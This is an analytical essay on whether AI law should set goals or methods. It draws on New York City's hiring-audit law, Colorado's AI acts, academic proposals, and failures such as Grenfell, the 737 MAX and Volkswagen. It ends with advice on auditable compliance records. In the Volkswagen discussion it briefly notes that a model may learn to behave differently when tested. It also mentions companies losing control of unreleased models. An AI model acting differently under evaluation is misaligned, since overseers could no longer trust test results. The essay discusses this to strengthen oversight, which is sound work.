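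The New York State Comptroller audited the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied on complaints, but three-quarters of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. The department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The department had not followed its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

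A fixed measure did not make compliance easy to check, even from public documents. The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including better routing of complaints, staff training, written procedures and, where appropriate, interviews and demonstrations of the tools. It has since gained a new commissioner, a larger budget and a research and analytics division, and WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) lists algorithmic decision-making among the department's priorities. The New York City Council's *A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report* also orders a study of how these tools affect employees. These steps could improve checks of the audits that employers publish, but employers would still decide whether the law covers them.

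### Colorado's repealed duty of care

Colorado came closer to goal-based regulation. According to News From The States, its 2024 law, Senate Bill 24-205, would have required developers and deployers to assess risks and take reasonable steps to protect people from discrimination in jobs, housing, healthcare and insurance. Much like Britain's 1974 factory law, it combined a broad principle with a management-based duty. It would have been a valuable test of whether "reasonable steps" has a definite meaning for an algorithm.

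The test did not happen because the law never took effect. It was due to start on 30 June 2026, but a federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement on 27 April (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*), and the state replaced it on 14 May (LawFuel, 2026, *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act*). Two months later, a Trump administration proposal aimed at state AI laws still mentioned Colorado's ban on "algorithmic discrimination" (Sequeira, 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*).

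The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. It drops the duty to take reasonable steps against discrimination but retains duties to disclose information and keep records. A deployer must tell people when a covered system will materially influence an important decision about them, such as a decision about a job or loan. If the decision goes against someone, the deployer must explain the system's role within 30 days and, where commercially reasonable, offer a review by a trained person who can overrule the result. Developers must describe intended uses, training data and known limitations to deployers. Developers and deployers must both keep records for at least three years, but the records only need to show that they met the law's duties, which do not include calculating an impact ratio.

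Discrimination remains illegal under Colorado's older laws, and complying with the new law is no defence. The records may help a rejected applicant's lawyer find out which version of a tool the employer used, but they need not contain evidence of whether the tool was fair. The legislature gave the state's Department of Law $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would take less than half of one employee's time.

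As of late November 2026, the law was still on course to take effect in January, according to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026). The attorney general published interim draft rules in October and said enforcement would focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), the US Chamber of Commerce objected that this promise is not binding and asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the date the first duties take effect.

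### What a general-purpose developer can promise

Most employers lease their hiring tools, yet New York City's law applies only to the employer. *Null Compliance* notes that employers and their auditors usually lack direct access to the software's inner workings or training data. The problem is worse for a general-purpose model, whose developer may not know that anyone is using it for hiring.

Such a developer can't promise an impact ratio, because the ratio depends on who applies, what instructions the employer gives the model and where the employer sets the cutoff for acceptance. The developer can make promises about the model itself. It could submit thousands of pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's name and report how often the model ranks one above the other. This would detect some disparate treatment, but it would miss the impact of a rule about gaps in employment. The developer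 could also tell deployers about known weaknesses and warn them before an update, since a new version might suddenly change an employer's ratios.

In Colorado, a developer is liable for discrimination only to the extent that the deployer used the system in a way the developer intended, documented, marketed, configured or contracted for. The law also excludes a general chat tool if nobody markets, configures or intends it for important decisions and its use policy prohibits them. This is fair to a developer whose customer secretly breaks the rules, but it also lets a developer easily avoid responsibility by banning hiring decisions in its use policy and never checking whether customers comply. An employer that pasted 200 CVs into such a chatbot and asked for a ranking would probably bear the liability alone and have none of the documents that the maker of a specialised hiring tool must supply.

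A goal-based law could require the developer to enforce its own policy. The developer would have to look for prohibited uses while respecting customers' privacy, and record what it found and whether it warned or cut off the customer. It still wouldn't be responsible for every rejected applicant, but an auditor could check whether it had looked for prohibited uses.

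## Should developers choose their own methods?

The argument for letting developers choose how to meet the goals an authority sets has three premises, which are largely true: AI systems and their uses vary too much for one method to suit them all, methods go out of date faster than anyone can rewrite the rules, and developers know more about their systems than regulators do. But these premises alone don't show that the law should fix the goals and leave the methods open.

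### Variety

Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Regulating Multifunctionality*, compare a general-purpose model to a Swiss army knife. A regulator can describe in detail a good scalpel, or a good AI tool that only looks for tumours, because each has one job, but a chatbot has many. One study they cite counted more than 1,300 non-military uses of AI in the US federal government alone as of 2023. No single safeguard would deal with problems as different as an invented court case and a conversation that encourages a teenager to self-harm.

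However, most of this variety is in how models are used, and a frontier developer does much of its safety work before anyone uses the model. Schuett and colleagues note that only a handful of companies train frontier models. These companies all have weights to protect and models to test, so some common rules could suit them all.

Variety is also a problem for goal-based regulation. Coglianese and Crum extend Coglianese's doubts about performance standards to general-purpose models, whose results vary too much for an authority to monitor easily. If they are right, this variety is a good reason to make developers manage their own risks but a weak reason to hold them to a measured result.

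### Speed

For years, developers taught models to refuse harmful requests mainly through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training makes the kind they prefer more likely. By 2024, Schuett and colleagues report, research suggested that intervening on the model's internal representations of harmful behaviour might work better. A rule requiring the older method would have discouraged developers from looking for the newer one.

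Fast technical change is a strong argument against writing methods into a statute, but a weaker one against letting an agency require them. Legislation usually takes longest to update, and standards bodies can also be slow when many parties have to agree. But a legislature could let an expert agency amend technical rules within weeks. An old rule can also remain a useful minimum. For example, encryption can still help prevent theft after a better defence is developed.

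### Knowledge

Schuett and colleagues argue that developers are best placed to invent safety practices because they employ many of the leading researchers, pay them well and give them unrestricted access to the models. This matters most for elicitation, which means finding out everything a model can do by varying the instructions, adding tools or training it a little further. A model may fail a dangerous task on the first attempt but manage it after a week of expert effort. Different techniques work on different models, and the people who built a model usually know best which ones will work on it.

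But developers may know more than the regulator and still not know enough. According to Reed and colleagues, whose research Microsoft funded, no company in the chain from developer to user has a complete picture of the system. Companies keep what they know about risks to themselves for commercial reasons, and some risks appear only when one company's technology is combined with another's. The behaviour of an AI agent can also drift as it interacts with the world.

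Fear of liability can discourage a company from looking for risks as well as from writing them down. Reed and colleagues point out that a company that does little monitoring can plead ignorance. A law that relies on developers' knowledge of risks therefore has to require them to look for those risks.

Even then, the conclusion follows only if developers will use what they know to reach the public's goal. The leading advocates of discretion don't assume they will, and all want someone outside the company to check.

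### A leash, and someone to hold it

Coglianese and Crum's *Leashes, not guardrails* objects to the usual comparison of AI rules to guardrails. Guardrails stay in place and work without supervision, but fixed rules can't cover all of AI's uses because there are too many and new ones keep appearing. Rules that work like a leash give developers room to explore, but they protect the public only while someone supervises the developers.

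The "leash" they propose is a management-based requirement. The company would have a plan that covers what its system is for and how people use it, and would keep revising that plan in light of results. The law could also require the company to test its own system by attacking it during training, collect reports of harm after release, and show the regulator its documents and training data.

Coglianese and Crum give the example of a self-driving test car that killed a woman crossing a road in Arizona at night in 2018. The software detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but couldn't determine whether she was a pedestrian, a cyclist or something else. The human monitor was allegedly watching television on her phone. Coglianese and Crum suggest that an outside reviewer of the company's plan might have asked for more testing at night. This suggestion benefits from hindsight, but a written plan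 gives a reviewer a chance to notice a missing test. The regulator would have had to think of that test in advance if it had relied on a fixed list of required tests.

Coglianese and Crum attach several conditions:

- *Enough potential harm.* The regulator should first ask whether the law would regulate a person doing the same task. If not, it should ask what is the worst the AI could do. A bad film recommender loses customers, but a robotic pizza-delivery car can cause a crash. The regulator should also compare the AI's mistakes with those people already make.
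- *Strictness to match.* Requirements should tighten with the possible harm and with a bad history. If a system has leaked private data, its developer might have to monitor it more often, or get the regulator's approval for its plan.
- *Matching aims.* The regulator should check that the company's aims fit the public's, and that the system's training fits the company's aims. A social media company may sincerely want to protect teenagers and still train its algorithm to maximise the time they spend watching.
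- *Outside checks.* Regulators or third parties should audit the work so that it doesn't decay into paperwork, and the law should specify what information they receive.

In *Regulating Multifunctionality*, Coglianese and Crum also accept prescriptive rules where the right step is obvious. For example, a law might require a chatbot to give details of a mental health crisis line when a user asks how to self-harm. They add that the regulator needs enough money, excellent staff and leaders, and a culture committed to doing the job well.

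Much of the argument depends on these conditions. Coglianese and Crum cite falls in toxic pollution and food poisoning under similar duties, but a legislature that copied the planning duty without the auditors and staff would have nobody to enforce it.

### Principles first, rules later

Schuett and colleagues propose four questions to set the most specific wording that each requirement should have:

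| Question | Points towards a specific rule | Points towards a principle |
|---|---|---|
| How well do experts understand the risk? | They largely agree on how the harm would come about | The risk is disputed or changing quickly |
| Is it clear what would reduce it? | Good practice exists | Practice is new, or depends on the setting |
| How much does legal certainty matter? | Companies need to know in advance exactly what the law allows | Other aims, such as lower risk, matter more |
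| Do the company's incentives match the public's? | They diverge, and oversight is weak | They match, or oversight is close |

A second question is whether the legislature, a regulator or a standards body should fill in the detail. The best candidate has the expertise and information, can update its text easily, shares the public's aims, and answers to someone who can overrule it. A standards body dominated by industry, for instance, may care more about lowering its members' costs than about harm to outsiders.

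The answer depends on the requirement. Schuett and colleagues think that duties to report information about a model can already be quite specific, because governments know roughly what to ask for and companies have commercial reasons to say little. They would keep duties to test for dangerous capabilities abstract, because the science was young in 2024 and developers were better at eliciting those capabilities than any public body. The most abstract version of a testing duty would require only that developers use adequate methods. A slightly more specific version might name the kinds of capability to test and require independent testers to take part.

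The fourth question creates a difficulty for their proposal. They assume that frontier developers' incentives do not match the public interest, which by their criteria favours specific rules or very close oversight. They admit that it's unclear whether this mismatch favours rules or principles, since a company that can't be trusted with a principle may also look for loopholes in a rule. They therefore choose principles with unusually close oversight. Developers might have to submit a safety case before releasing a model, and regulators might work permanently in developers' offices. Outsiders would test the models and check whether companies had followed their own safety policies.

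The case for letting developers choose their own methods depends on an openly stated assumption that regulators can judge a developer's practices more easily than they can write detailed rules. That seems right for mistakes in a developer's written reasoning, since an examiner can often spot a bad argument without being able to write a good one. The assumption is less convincing for omissions, because a regulator who has never carried out elicitation may not realise that a developer skipped the most revealing technique.

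Schuett and colleagues set no date for the later move to specific rules, which depends on good practice emerging and regulators gaining skill. An industry comfortable with a principle may always be able to argue that the science isn't ready. A legislature could guard against indefinite delay by requiring the authority to apply the four questions to every principle each year and publish its answers.

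### Conflicts of interest

The developer is the best-informed party, but it also has the most to gain from a lenient method. Suppose a developer can test a model for dangerous capabilities with either two weeks of ordinary questions or three months of expert elicitation. The shorter test is cheaper, allows an earlier release, and is less likely to find anything that would require expensive safeguards. Both count as testing, and an outsider who sees only that the test found no dangerous capabilities can't tell how thoroughly the developer looked.

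Schuett and colleagues expect competition to push developers to spend too little on safety, particularly if they believe the winner will take everything. Other people would bear much of the harm from a disaster, and the developer might be unable to compensate them fully.

A prescriptive rule would not remove the developer's conflict of interest, because companies also cheat on fixed tests, as Volkswagen did with diesel emissions. But discretion gives a developer more ways to favour itself without breaking any rule. The developer should at least have to record which methods it considered, why it rejected the stricter ones, and who made the decision. The authority should be able to reject the choice before release, while a longer test can still affect the outcome.

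### Lawyers and guidance

Vague duties favour large companies. Britain's small businesses struggled with the "reasonably practicable" standard, and a small AI company may likewise spend money on precautions it doesn't need or give up on a useful product. A large rival may instead pay lawyers to defend an interpretation that costs less to comply with. Schuett and colleagues argue only that frontier developers can bear the uncertainty. The obvious remedy is to keep the broadest duties for the largest developers and give small companies specific steps to follow.

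Companies of every size will ask the authority what a vague duty means, and the answer can weaken the goal. Reed and colleagues describe this in UK financial regulation and in data protection, where the law requires companies to achieve outcomes and, in theory, the reason for a failure is irrelevant. Regulators tend to go easier on companies that followed their published guidance. The duty then becomes something like due diligence, which is stricter than reasonable care but well short of a guarantee. Companies need guidance, so an authority should say plainly that following it may reduce the penalty but does not prove that the company met the goal.

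### Staff who can judge

The case for discretion relies on two claims that are hard to reconcile, that regulators know too little to choose a method and that they know enough to tell a good one from a bad one. Discretion may even add to their work. If five developers use five different methods, regulators have to understand all five, whereas under a prescriptive rule they would have to understand only one.

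Schuett and colleagues reply that regulators can draw on independent experts while urgently building up their own staff. They also want regulators to work closely with developers, and they acknowledge the risk of regulatory capture. An official who relies on a developer to explain its tests may come to see those tests as the developer does.

Prescriptive rules also need capable staff. New York City's officials struggled to check bias audits even though the city had specified the formula. The shortage of such staff is therefore a reason to fund the authority before the duties begin, whichever kind of rule the legislature chooses.

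### Public values in private choices

Choosing a method can settle a question of public values, much as choosing a fairness measure does. For example, a developer might filter questions about viruses to stop someone from making a weapon. A strict filter will also block questions from students, nurses and vaccine researchers, while a loose one will let through more of the dangerous questions. If the law sets a goal only for stopping attackers, the developer decides how much weight to give the interests of legitimate users.

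Schuett and colleagues argue that democratic governments should have a say in how companies develop technology that could transform society. When reducing one type of error in a filter increases another, the authority could require the developer to report both error rates, and could then set a limit on each. The developer would still choose how to build the filter.

### The September 2026 letter to the Senate

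On 16 September 2026, 20 organisations and five individuals wrote to the leaders of the US Senate to ask for a law under which the government, not AI companies, sets binding and enforceable safety standards. The campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) signed alongside groups as different as Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies. They wrote that AI companies "cannot be trusted with setting the rules that protect public safety".

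The signatories cited that summer's incidents involving AI agents, whistleblowers' accounts, and companies that had not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models. They also asked for mandatory, independent audits and a federal law that lets states go further.

The letter doesn't say whether the government should set goals, methods or both. If the signatories mean a binding standard to be a result that developers must achieve, they are asking for something close to goal-based regulation. Their complaint applies most directly to a system in which each developer writes its own safety framework and the law only requires the developer to publish and follow it. The incidents are good evidence that voluntary promises are not enough, but much weaker evidence that officials would have known which methods could have prevented them.

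### Regulating the company

A legislature must also decide whether a goal applies to a model, a use, or a company. AI laws have usually imposed duties tied to a model or a use. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, propose tying them to the company instead.

Their objection to regulating the model starts with California's Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024. It would have covered models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations. That same month, OpenAI released o1, which performs better the longer it works on an answer, so much of its ability comes from computation after training. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, but the bill would almost certainly not have covered it. Training computation is also hard to count. Lawmakers would have to decide whether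 to include failed training runs, or the computation that one model uses to write training data for another.

Regulating uses of AI can spread the burden widely. Under a 2025 Texas bill, House Bill 1709, a company that advertised a job on social media might have needed a risk plan and an impact assessment, because the site's algorithm affects who sees the advertisement. Users also can't do much about faults that arise in training, such as a tendency to deceive.

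Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead cover any company that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The figure is illustrative. A high threshold would spare start-ups the cost of interpreting broad duties and let a small authority concentrate on a few companies.

A goal set for the whole company covers more of a developer's conduct than one set for each model. A duty to make each model safe would not cover a stolen training technique, a badly vetted employee who sabotages safety systems, or the quiet abolition of an internal safety committee. It could also miss a danger that comes from two models together. A skilled agent might know nothing about biological weapons, while a weaker model has the knowledge but can do little with it, and each might pass its own test. A company-level goal would make the developer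 responsible for the combination.

Reporting would change as well. If a law requires a report on every new model, someone has to decide whether a modified old model counts as new. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that a company could instead report at regular intervals on any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies across all its systems, and separately whenever it makes a decision that could greatly increase risk.

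A company might try to stay below the threshold by dividing its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking, labour and bankruptcy law already have ways to treat connected companies as one, and that evasion would be obvious among so few firms. They concede that they have no very good answer to dangerous models from companies that spend far less. If many cheap models could help someone make a biological weapon, rules for the biggest spenders would not be enough.

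Deciding whether rules should target companies or products also doesn't settle how much discretion a developer should have. Ball and Ramakrishnan take no position on the duties themselves, which could range from simple disclosure to the constant inspection that nuclear plants face. Some goals still fit a product better. A limit on dangerous medical answers applies naturally to a particular chatbot, because a company could hide a bad chatbot in an average across all its services. Protection against theft applies better to the company, since a thief can exploit its weakest office, contractor or server.

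## What other industries' experience shows

Factories, food processors, builders and vehicle makers have worked under goals and planning duties for decades, so there is some evidence on how well it works to leave methods to companies, though less than one might expect. The US National Academies' *Summary Assessment*, the closing chapter of a 2018 study of safety rules for pipelines and offshore oil, finds that there is little systematic research on which type of rule works for which problem, and that claims about them are too often anecdotal. *Flexible Environmental Regulation* (Bennear and Coglianese, 2012) concludes that many flexible approaches to American pollution control "can sometimes work, to some degree".

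### Pollution plans in 14 American states

One of the better tests is a 1989 Massachusetts law on toxic chemicals. *Management-Based Strategies* (Coglianese and Nash, 2006) traces the law to a cluster of childhood leukaemia cases in Woburn that many residents blamed on contamination. Campaigners looked strong enough to win a ban on many chemicals, so industry negotiated a planning law instead. A factory had to analyse how toxic chemicals moved through its site, write a plan to use less of them, get a state-authorised planner to certify the plan, and report on its planning to the state. It did not have to carry out the plan, and the law set no target for any factory. Fourteen states eventually had laws of this kind.

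*Are management-based regulations effective?* (Bennear, 2007) found that manufacturing plants under state planning laws cut the total weight of toxic chemicals they released by more than other plants did. They were also more likely to reduce pollution at its source, for instance by using less of a solvent. The study covered just over 31,000 plants. Some states adopted planning laws in the 1990s and others did not, so Bennear could compare the change in releases at plants under these laws with the change at plants elsewhere. Comparing changes rather than levels keeps a state with unusually dirty industry from distorting the result. These laws are management-based requirements with no goal attached, so anyone who expects plans to turn into paperwork should have expected them to achieve very little.

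The extra reduction was roughly 30%, which is a lot for a law that didn't require anyone to reduce anything. It seems to have faded after about six years. The National Academies' *Considerations for Choosing a Regulatory Design* cites Bennear among the evidence that the effects of required planning are hard to sustain. It suggests that managers start thinking about neglected problems and solve the easy ones, and then find it harder to keep up the effort. People in the offshore oil industry call the paperwork that remains "pencil-whipping". Another possible explanation for the fading is that plants in the other states eventually found the same easy savings and caught up.

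The study has other limits. Plants reported their own releases. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, a working paper on the same kind of programme, notes that closer monitoring can raise or lower reported releases, depending on whether regulators can verify the reports. A plant's first careful inventory may also reveal releases it had not known about, which would make the law look worse than it was. Plants had to report a chemical only if they handled more than a threshold amount, so a small cut in use could remove a plant's releases from the data. The National Academies mention small firms that avoided a different planning rule by storing hazardous chemicals off site, sometimes in unsafe conditions. Weight is also a poor measure of harm, since a pound of one chemical can be far more dangerous than a pound of another.

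The states also chose whether to adopt a law. If campaigners were growing stronger during the 1990s in the states that adopted one, as they had in Massachusetts, they might have pushed factories to clean up without any law. The comparison plants were also subject to the national Pollution Prevention Act of 1990, which *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* found had a significant effect of its own. Bennear's result is still good evidence that a duty to plan can change what companies do, but it is weaker evidence about how much harm the planning prevented.

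Research on companies' own environmental management systems, which involve similar planning, is mixed. Coglianese and Nash think the weight of the evidence favours them, but much of it is correlation. One wood-products company introduced its system after the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had sued it over illegal air releases, so the lawsuit may have had more effect than the system. The most worrying result for anyone who relies on records is that British sites with such systems were better at keeping records and training staff but had no fewer accidents or enforcement actions than similar sites without them. An auditor who checked only the records and training would have rated the sites with systems higher, even though they were no safer. In *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, which sums up a Harvard research conference, Coglianese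 and Nash judge the benefits of such strategies too small and unreliable to make them the mainstay of environmental protection.

### Hazard plans for juice

American food law sets the kind of goal that the pollution laws lacked. A 2001 federal rule requires most juice processors to treat their juice to reduce the number of the most resistant dangerous microbes likely to be in it by a factor of 100,000. If every bottle started with 1,000 of these microbes, about one bottle in 100 would still contain one after treatment. Processors may use heat, ultraviolet light or another treatment that achieves this reduction.

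The rule combines this performance standard with a planning duty called hazard analysis and critical control points. The processor lists what could contaminate the juice, finds the steps where it can control each hazard, and sets a limit for each step, such as a minimum temperature for a minimum time. Staff log the readings and write down what they did whenever a reading missed the limit. Food and Drug Administration inspectors can read the logs.

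Coglianese and Crum cite a 2017 evaluation by Travis Minor and Matt Parrett as evidence that foodborne illness fell after such planning became compulsory. The fall is encouraging, but the rule doesn't explain all of it. In 1996, Odwalla's unpasteurised apple juice caused an outbreak that killed a child, and the company began pasteurising within months, years before the rule. Any estimate of the rule's effect has to separate it from the effects of changes that frightened companies made anyway.

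Even so, the juice rule is a good example of how a record can support a goal. Microbiologists know how many bacteria die at a given temperature in a given time, so an inspector who reads a temperature log learns something definite about the safety of the juice. Nobody knows how much danger a month of testing removes from an AI model, so an inspector learns much less from a log showing that the testing took place.

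Goal-based rules were harder to enforce in the meat industry. The Department of Agriculture tried to close a Texas meat-grinding plant that had repeatedly failed salmonella tests. In 2001 a federal appeals court ruled that the department had no power to close the plant on that basis, partly because the bacteria could have come from the meat the company bought. A deployer whose hiring tool failed a fairness test could make a similar argument about the model it leased. The law has to specify in advance who is responsible for a fault that passes down the supply chain.

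### Four failures and a rival explanation

The remaining cases are famous disasters, so they can show how a goal-based regime fails but not how often. Defenders of goal-based regulation can reply to each case that the goal was fine and the checking was weak. One way to test this reply is to ask whether a competent checker could have enforced the goal as written, and whether the same weak checkers would have done better with a prescriptive rule.

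**Leaky homes.** New Zealand adopted a performance-based building code in the early 1990s. Outside walls had to keep out water that could cause undue dampness or damage, and the structure had to last at least 50 years. A builder could follow a design that the government had accepted in advance, or persuade the local council or a private certifier that another design met the code. Many builders fixed smooth, plaster-like cladding straight to the frame, leaving no gap for water to drain. Rain got in around windows and joints, and the frames rotted. In 2009 the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers estimated that about 42,000 homes were affected, at a total cost of around NZ$11 billion.

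The record for each house was mainly plans and a certificate that the finished building met the code. The checking was weak, and private certifiers depended on fees from the people whose work they approved. Even a competent inspector would have struggled, because nobody can see on completion whether a wall will stay dry for years. The National Academies, citing the political scientist Peter May, say enforcement failed because the standards were so vague that regulators found it difficult to ensure performance.

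A prescriptive rule would have helped only if it had been the right one. In the late 1990s, the officially accepted designs allowed frames of untreated pine, which rots quickly once wet, so some builders who followed them built houses that decayed. The vague goal was still a good part of the problem, because it gave inspectors nothing they could test in a new wall. The government afterwards sensibly kept the performance-based code but rewrote the accepted designs, which now call for treated timber and a drained cavity behind riskier claddings.

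**Grenfell Tower.** A fire at Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in west London, killed 72 people in June 2017. It spread up the building through cladding that contractors had added in a recent refurbishment. The cladding was made of aluminium panels with a core of polyethylene, a plastic that burns fiercely. English building regulations required external walls to "adequately resist the spread of fire", taking account of the building's height, use and position. The designers and contractors chose how to meet this requirement, and the local council's building control department checked their work.

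The public inquiry's final report, published in September 2024, found failures at almost every stage. The government's guidance let builders rely on a fire rating called Class 0, which was based on small tests of a panel's surface and gave little indication of how a complete wall would burn. In 2001, panels with a polyethylene core and a Class 0 rating burned violently in a large-scale test done for the government, which neither published the result nor tightened the guidance. The inquiry also found that manufacturers had misled the market. Celotex, which made most of the insulation, had passed a fire test using a wall with extra fire-resistant boards, then omitted the boards from its description of the test.

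Anyone checking the project's own records should have noticed a problem. A fire consultancy, Exova, wrote that the refurbishment would not worsen the spread of fire over the outside of the building and that a later version of its report would confirm this, but no later version appeared. An auditor with no expertise in cladding could have discovered this by asking for the later version, but building control approved the work without it.

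Checking was therefore weak, and many of the people involved also treated the guidance as if it were the law. The inquiry recommended that the guidance warn readers that following it will not necessarily satisfy the legal requirement, which makes sense only if the requirement stays. But the government had already moved partway towards a prescriptive rule in 2018, when it banned combustible materials from the external walls of new blocks of flats above 18 metres. An inspector can enforce that ban far more easily than judge whether a wall resists fire "adequately". Setting only a goal seems a poor choice when a particular material is known to be deadly.

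**The Boeing 737 MAX.** Two 737 MAX airliners crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software called MCAS relied on a single sensor, which was faulty, and repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down. The goal was much clearer than in the two building cases. Aviation rules limit failures that would destroy an aircraft to one in a billion hours, and allow less severe failures to be more frequent. Boeing chose the design and wrote the safety analysis. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) delegated much of the checking to Boeing employees authorised to act on its behalf.

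The analysis went wrong when Boeing judged how severe an MCAS failure would be. Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise and correct the problem within about four seconds, so it did not treat the failure as catastrophic and the strictest limit did not apply. According to a US House of Representatives committee that investigated the crashes, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator in 2012 and called the result catastrophic. Boeing later made MCAS more powerful without making sure that everyone at the FAA who needed to know was told. It also had a commercial reason to present the system as minor, since it had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training to fly the new model.

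Weak checking explains more of the failure here than in New Zealand. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had around 45 staff, while the Boeing unit that did delegated checks for the FAA had about 1,500. A competent and independent checker could have enforced the goal as written by asking for evidence on pilots' reaction times. But the form of the rule made checking harder, because the limit that applied depended on one assumption about pilots, which a reader could easily miss in a long analysis. A prescriptive rule against letting a single sensor control such a system would have been crude but easy to check, and the redesigned software compares two sensors.

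Developers' estimates of AI risk also depend on assumptions about people, for example that an employee supervising an AI agent will notice a harmful action in time to stop it. A developer should have to state each of these assumptions separately in its record, say who tested it, and include any results that contradicted it.

**Volkswagen.** American limits on nitrogen oxides from cars set a measurable standard and let the manufacturer choose the technology. The manufacturer must run set laboratory tests, report the results and describe any software that changes how the emissions controls work. The EPA reviews the application and repeats some of the tests. Software in Volkswagen's diesel cars detected the laboratory test from clues such as speed and steering wheel position, and turned the emissions controls down on the road. About 11 million cars worldwide contained the software.

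Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the difference by putting measuring equipment in the cars and driving them. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit for nitrogen oxides on the road. A BMW in the same study mostly complied, so the limit was achievable. Volkswagen gave regulators technical excuses for more than a year and admitted the cheating in September 2015, after regulators refused to approve its diesels for the next model year.

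The goal itself was useful because it gave the researchers a number to compare with their readings. The check failed because every manufacturer could predict it. A prescriptive rule would have done worse, since the cars contained working emissions equipment and would have passed an inspector's checklist. The National Academies note that people in many fields manipulate or invent data when they collect the figures they are judged by. The Academies suggest also monitoring measures outside the standard, which is roughly how the researchers caught Volkswagen.

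### What carries over to AI

In each of these failures, the checker accepted something easier to observe than the goal, such as a finished wall, a panel's rating, an estimate of pilots' reactions or a laboratory driving test. The National Academies call this the streetlight effect, after the story of a drunk who looks for his keys under a lamp because the light is better there. AI developers and regulators are at least as prone to it, because a score on a standard test is much easier to get than the result of weeks of expert elicitation.

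**Measurable outcomes.** Some AI goals can be measured directly, as car emissions can. An authority can count dangerous answers about medicines or calculate the impact ratio of a hiring tool, and the Volkswagen case suggests that it should do so in real use as well as in announced tests. Volkswagen's cheating required someone to write the software for it, but a model may learn to behave differently in tests without anyone intending it, so a developer could submit misleading results in good faith. For other goals, such as preventing a model from helping to cause an epidemic, an authority can't measure the outcome in real use. It has to rely on indirect evidence, which is where oversight of the 737 MAX failed.

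Food regulators have records of outbreaks and aviation has decades of crash investigations, but AI has a short history of incidents, and a model that caused one may be out of service before anyone finishes studying it. Data on near misses could help. The US offshore regulator has set up a system for reporting them, and the National Academies think such data can show whether a regulation is working, even if the data don't track major accidents closely enough to serve as a legal limit.

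Everyday accident rates are a poor measure of the risk of a catastrophe. In the offshore industry, reducing ordinary workplace injuries may have little effect on the causes of explosions and capsizings. For the same reason, a fall in wrong or offensive answers from chatbots would be weak evidence that the risk of a catastrophe had fallen.

**Mature engineering standards.** Pipeline regulators in the United States and Canada require operators to protect steel pipes from corrosion with a low-voltage current, because engineers know this works almost everywhere. Few AI safeguards have a comparable record. The US regulator also tried starting with broad planning duties, much as Schuett and colleagues recommend for AI, but operators were slower to learn risk modelling than it had expected. The regulator then had to develop its own expertise, and it has been adding detail to the duties to make them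 less ambiguous and to respond to poor safety performance.

New Zealand's untreated timber and England's Class 0 show the danger of approving a standard too early or keeping it too long. The danger is greater under a presumption of conformity, a legal rule that treats developers who follow an approved standard as having met the goal unless someone shows otherwise. An AI authority that approves a test method should set an expiry date for the approval. It should also publish any later result that casts doubt on the method, since the 2001 cladding test could have saved lives if builders had known about it.

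**Number of firms.** An AI authority could supervise frontier developers closely because there are only a handful of them. At the time of the National Academies' study, the US offshore regulator had about 125 inspectors for more than 2,000 facilities, and an inspector with a checklist often visited several in a day. The British and Norwegian offshore regulators had relatively large staffs and together oversaw fewer than 500 facilities. British inspectors spent days on a platform talking to workers and watching them work. An AI authority could not do the same for the thousands of companies that deploy the developers' models. Those companies may be more like America's small gas utilities, many of which objected to writing their own safety plans and preferred specific instructions. Their regulator eventually gave them a computer program to help write the plans.

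Having few firms also has drawbacks. Boeing is the only American maker of large airliners, and the FAA came to depend on its engineers. It is also harder to learn whether a law works. Bennear could estimate what a planning duty achieved because the data covered 31,000 factories and 14 states that changed their laws. There are perhaps ten AI developers, all changing their models every few months, so nobody will be able to separate the effect of a law from everything else that happened that year.

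## Records that an auditor can use

There are too few frontier developers to show statistically whether an AI law works, so judging the law depends heavily on what each developer writes down. An auditor usually arrives months after a decision, when the model has changed and some of the people who made the decision have left. A compliance record is auditable if a competent stranger can learn from it what the developer knew at the time, why it went ahead, and whether its evidence was sound.

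### What makes a record auditable

The developer has to write the record at the time, before it knows the outcome. Even honest people who write up a release decision after an accident will misremember how worried they were. Dates matter most for thresholds, which the developer should set before it sees any results.

The record also has to be complete, which mainly means including failed tests. If a model fails a safety test four times out of five, a developer that runs the test ten times has an 89% chance of at least one pass. If the developer keeps only that run, the auditor will see only a pass. One defence is to number every test before it starts, much as medical researchers register clinical trials in advance, so that a missing result leaves a gap in the numbering.

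An auditor should be able to start from the goal and trace it to the threshold, the test, the result and the decision. It should be just as easy to start from a safeguard and find the risk it addresses. A folder of 4,000 unlabelled test results is nearly useless to an auditor, even if it is complete.

Software can help reveal whether a record was changed after it was written. A hash is a short string of characters that a program calculates from a file, and changing even one comma produces a completely different string. If each entry contains the hash of the entry before it, and the developer deposits the latest hash with an outsider every week, nobody can rewrite an old entry without the change showing. But hashes can't show that an entry was true or that nobody left anything out.

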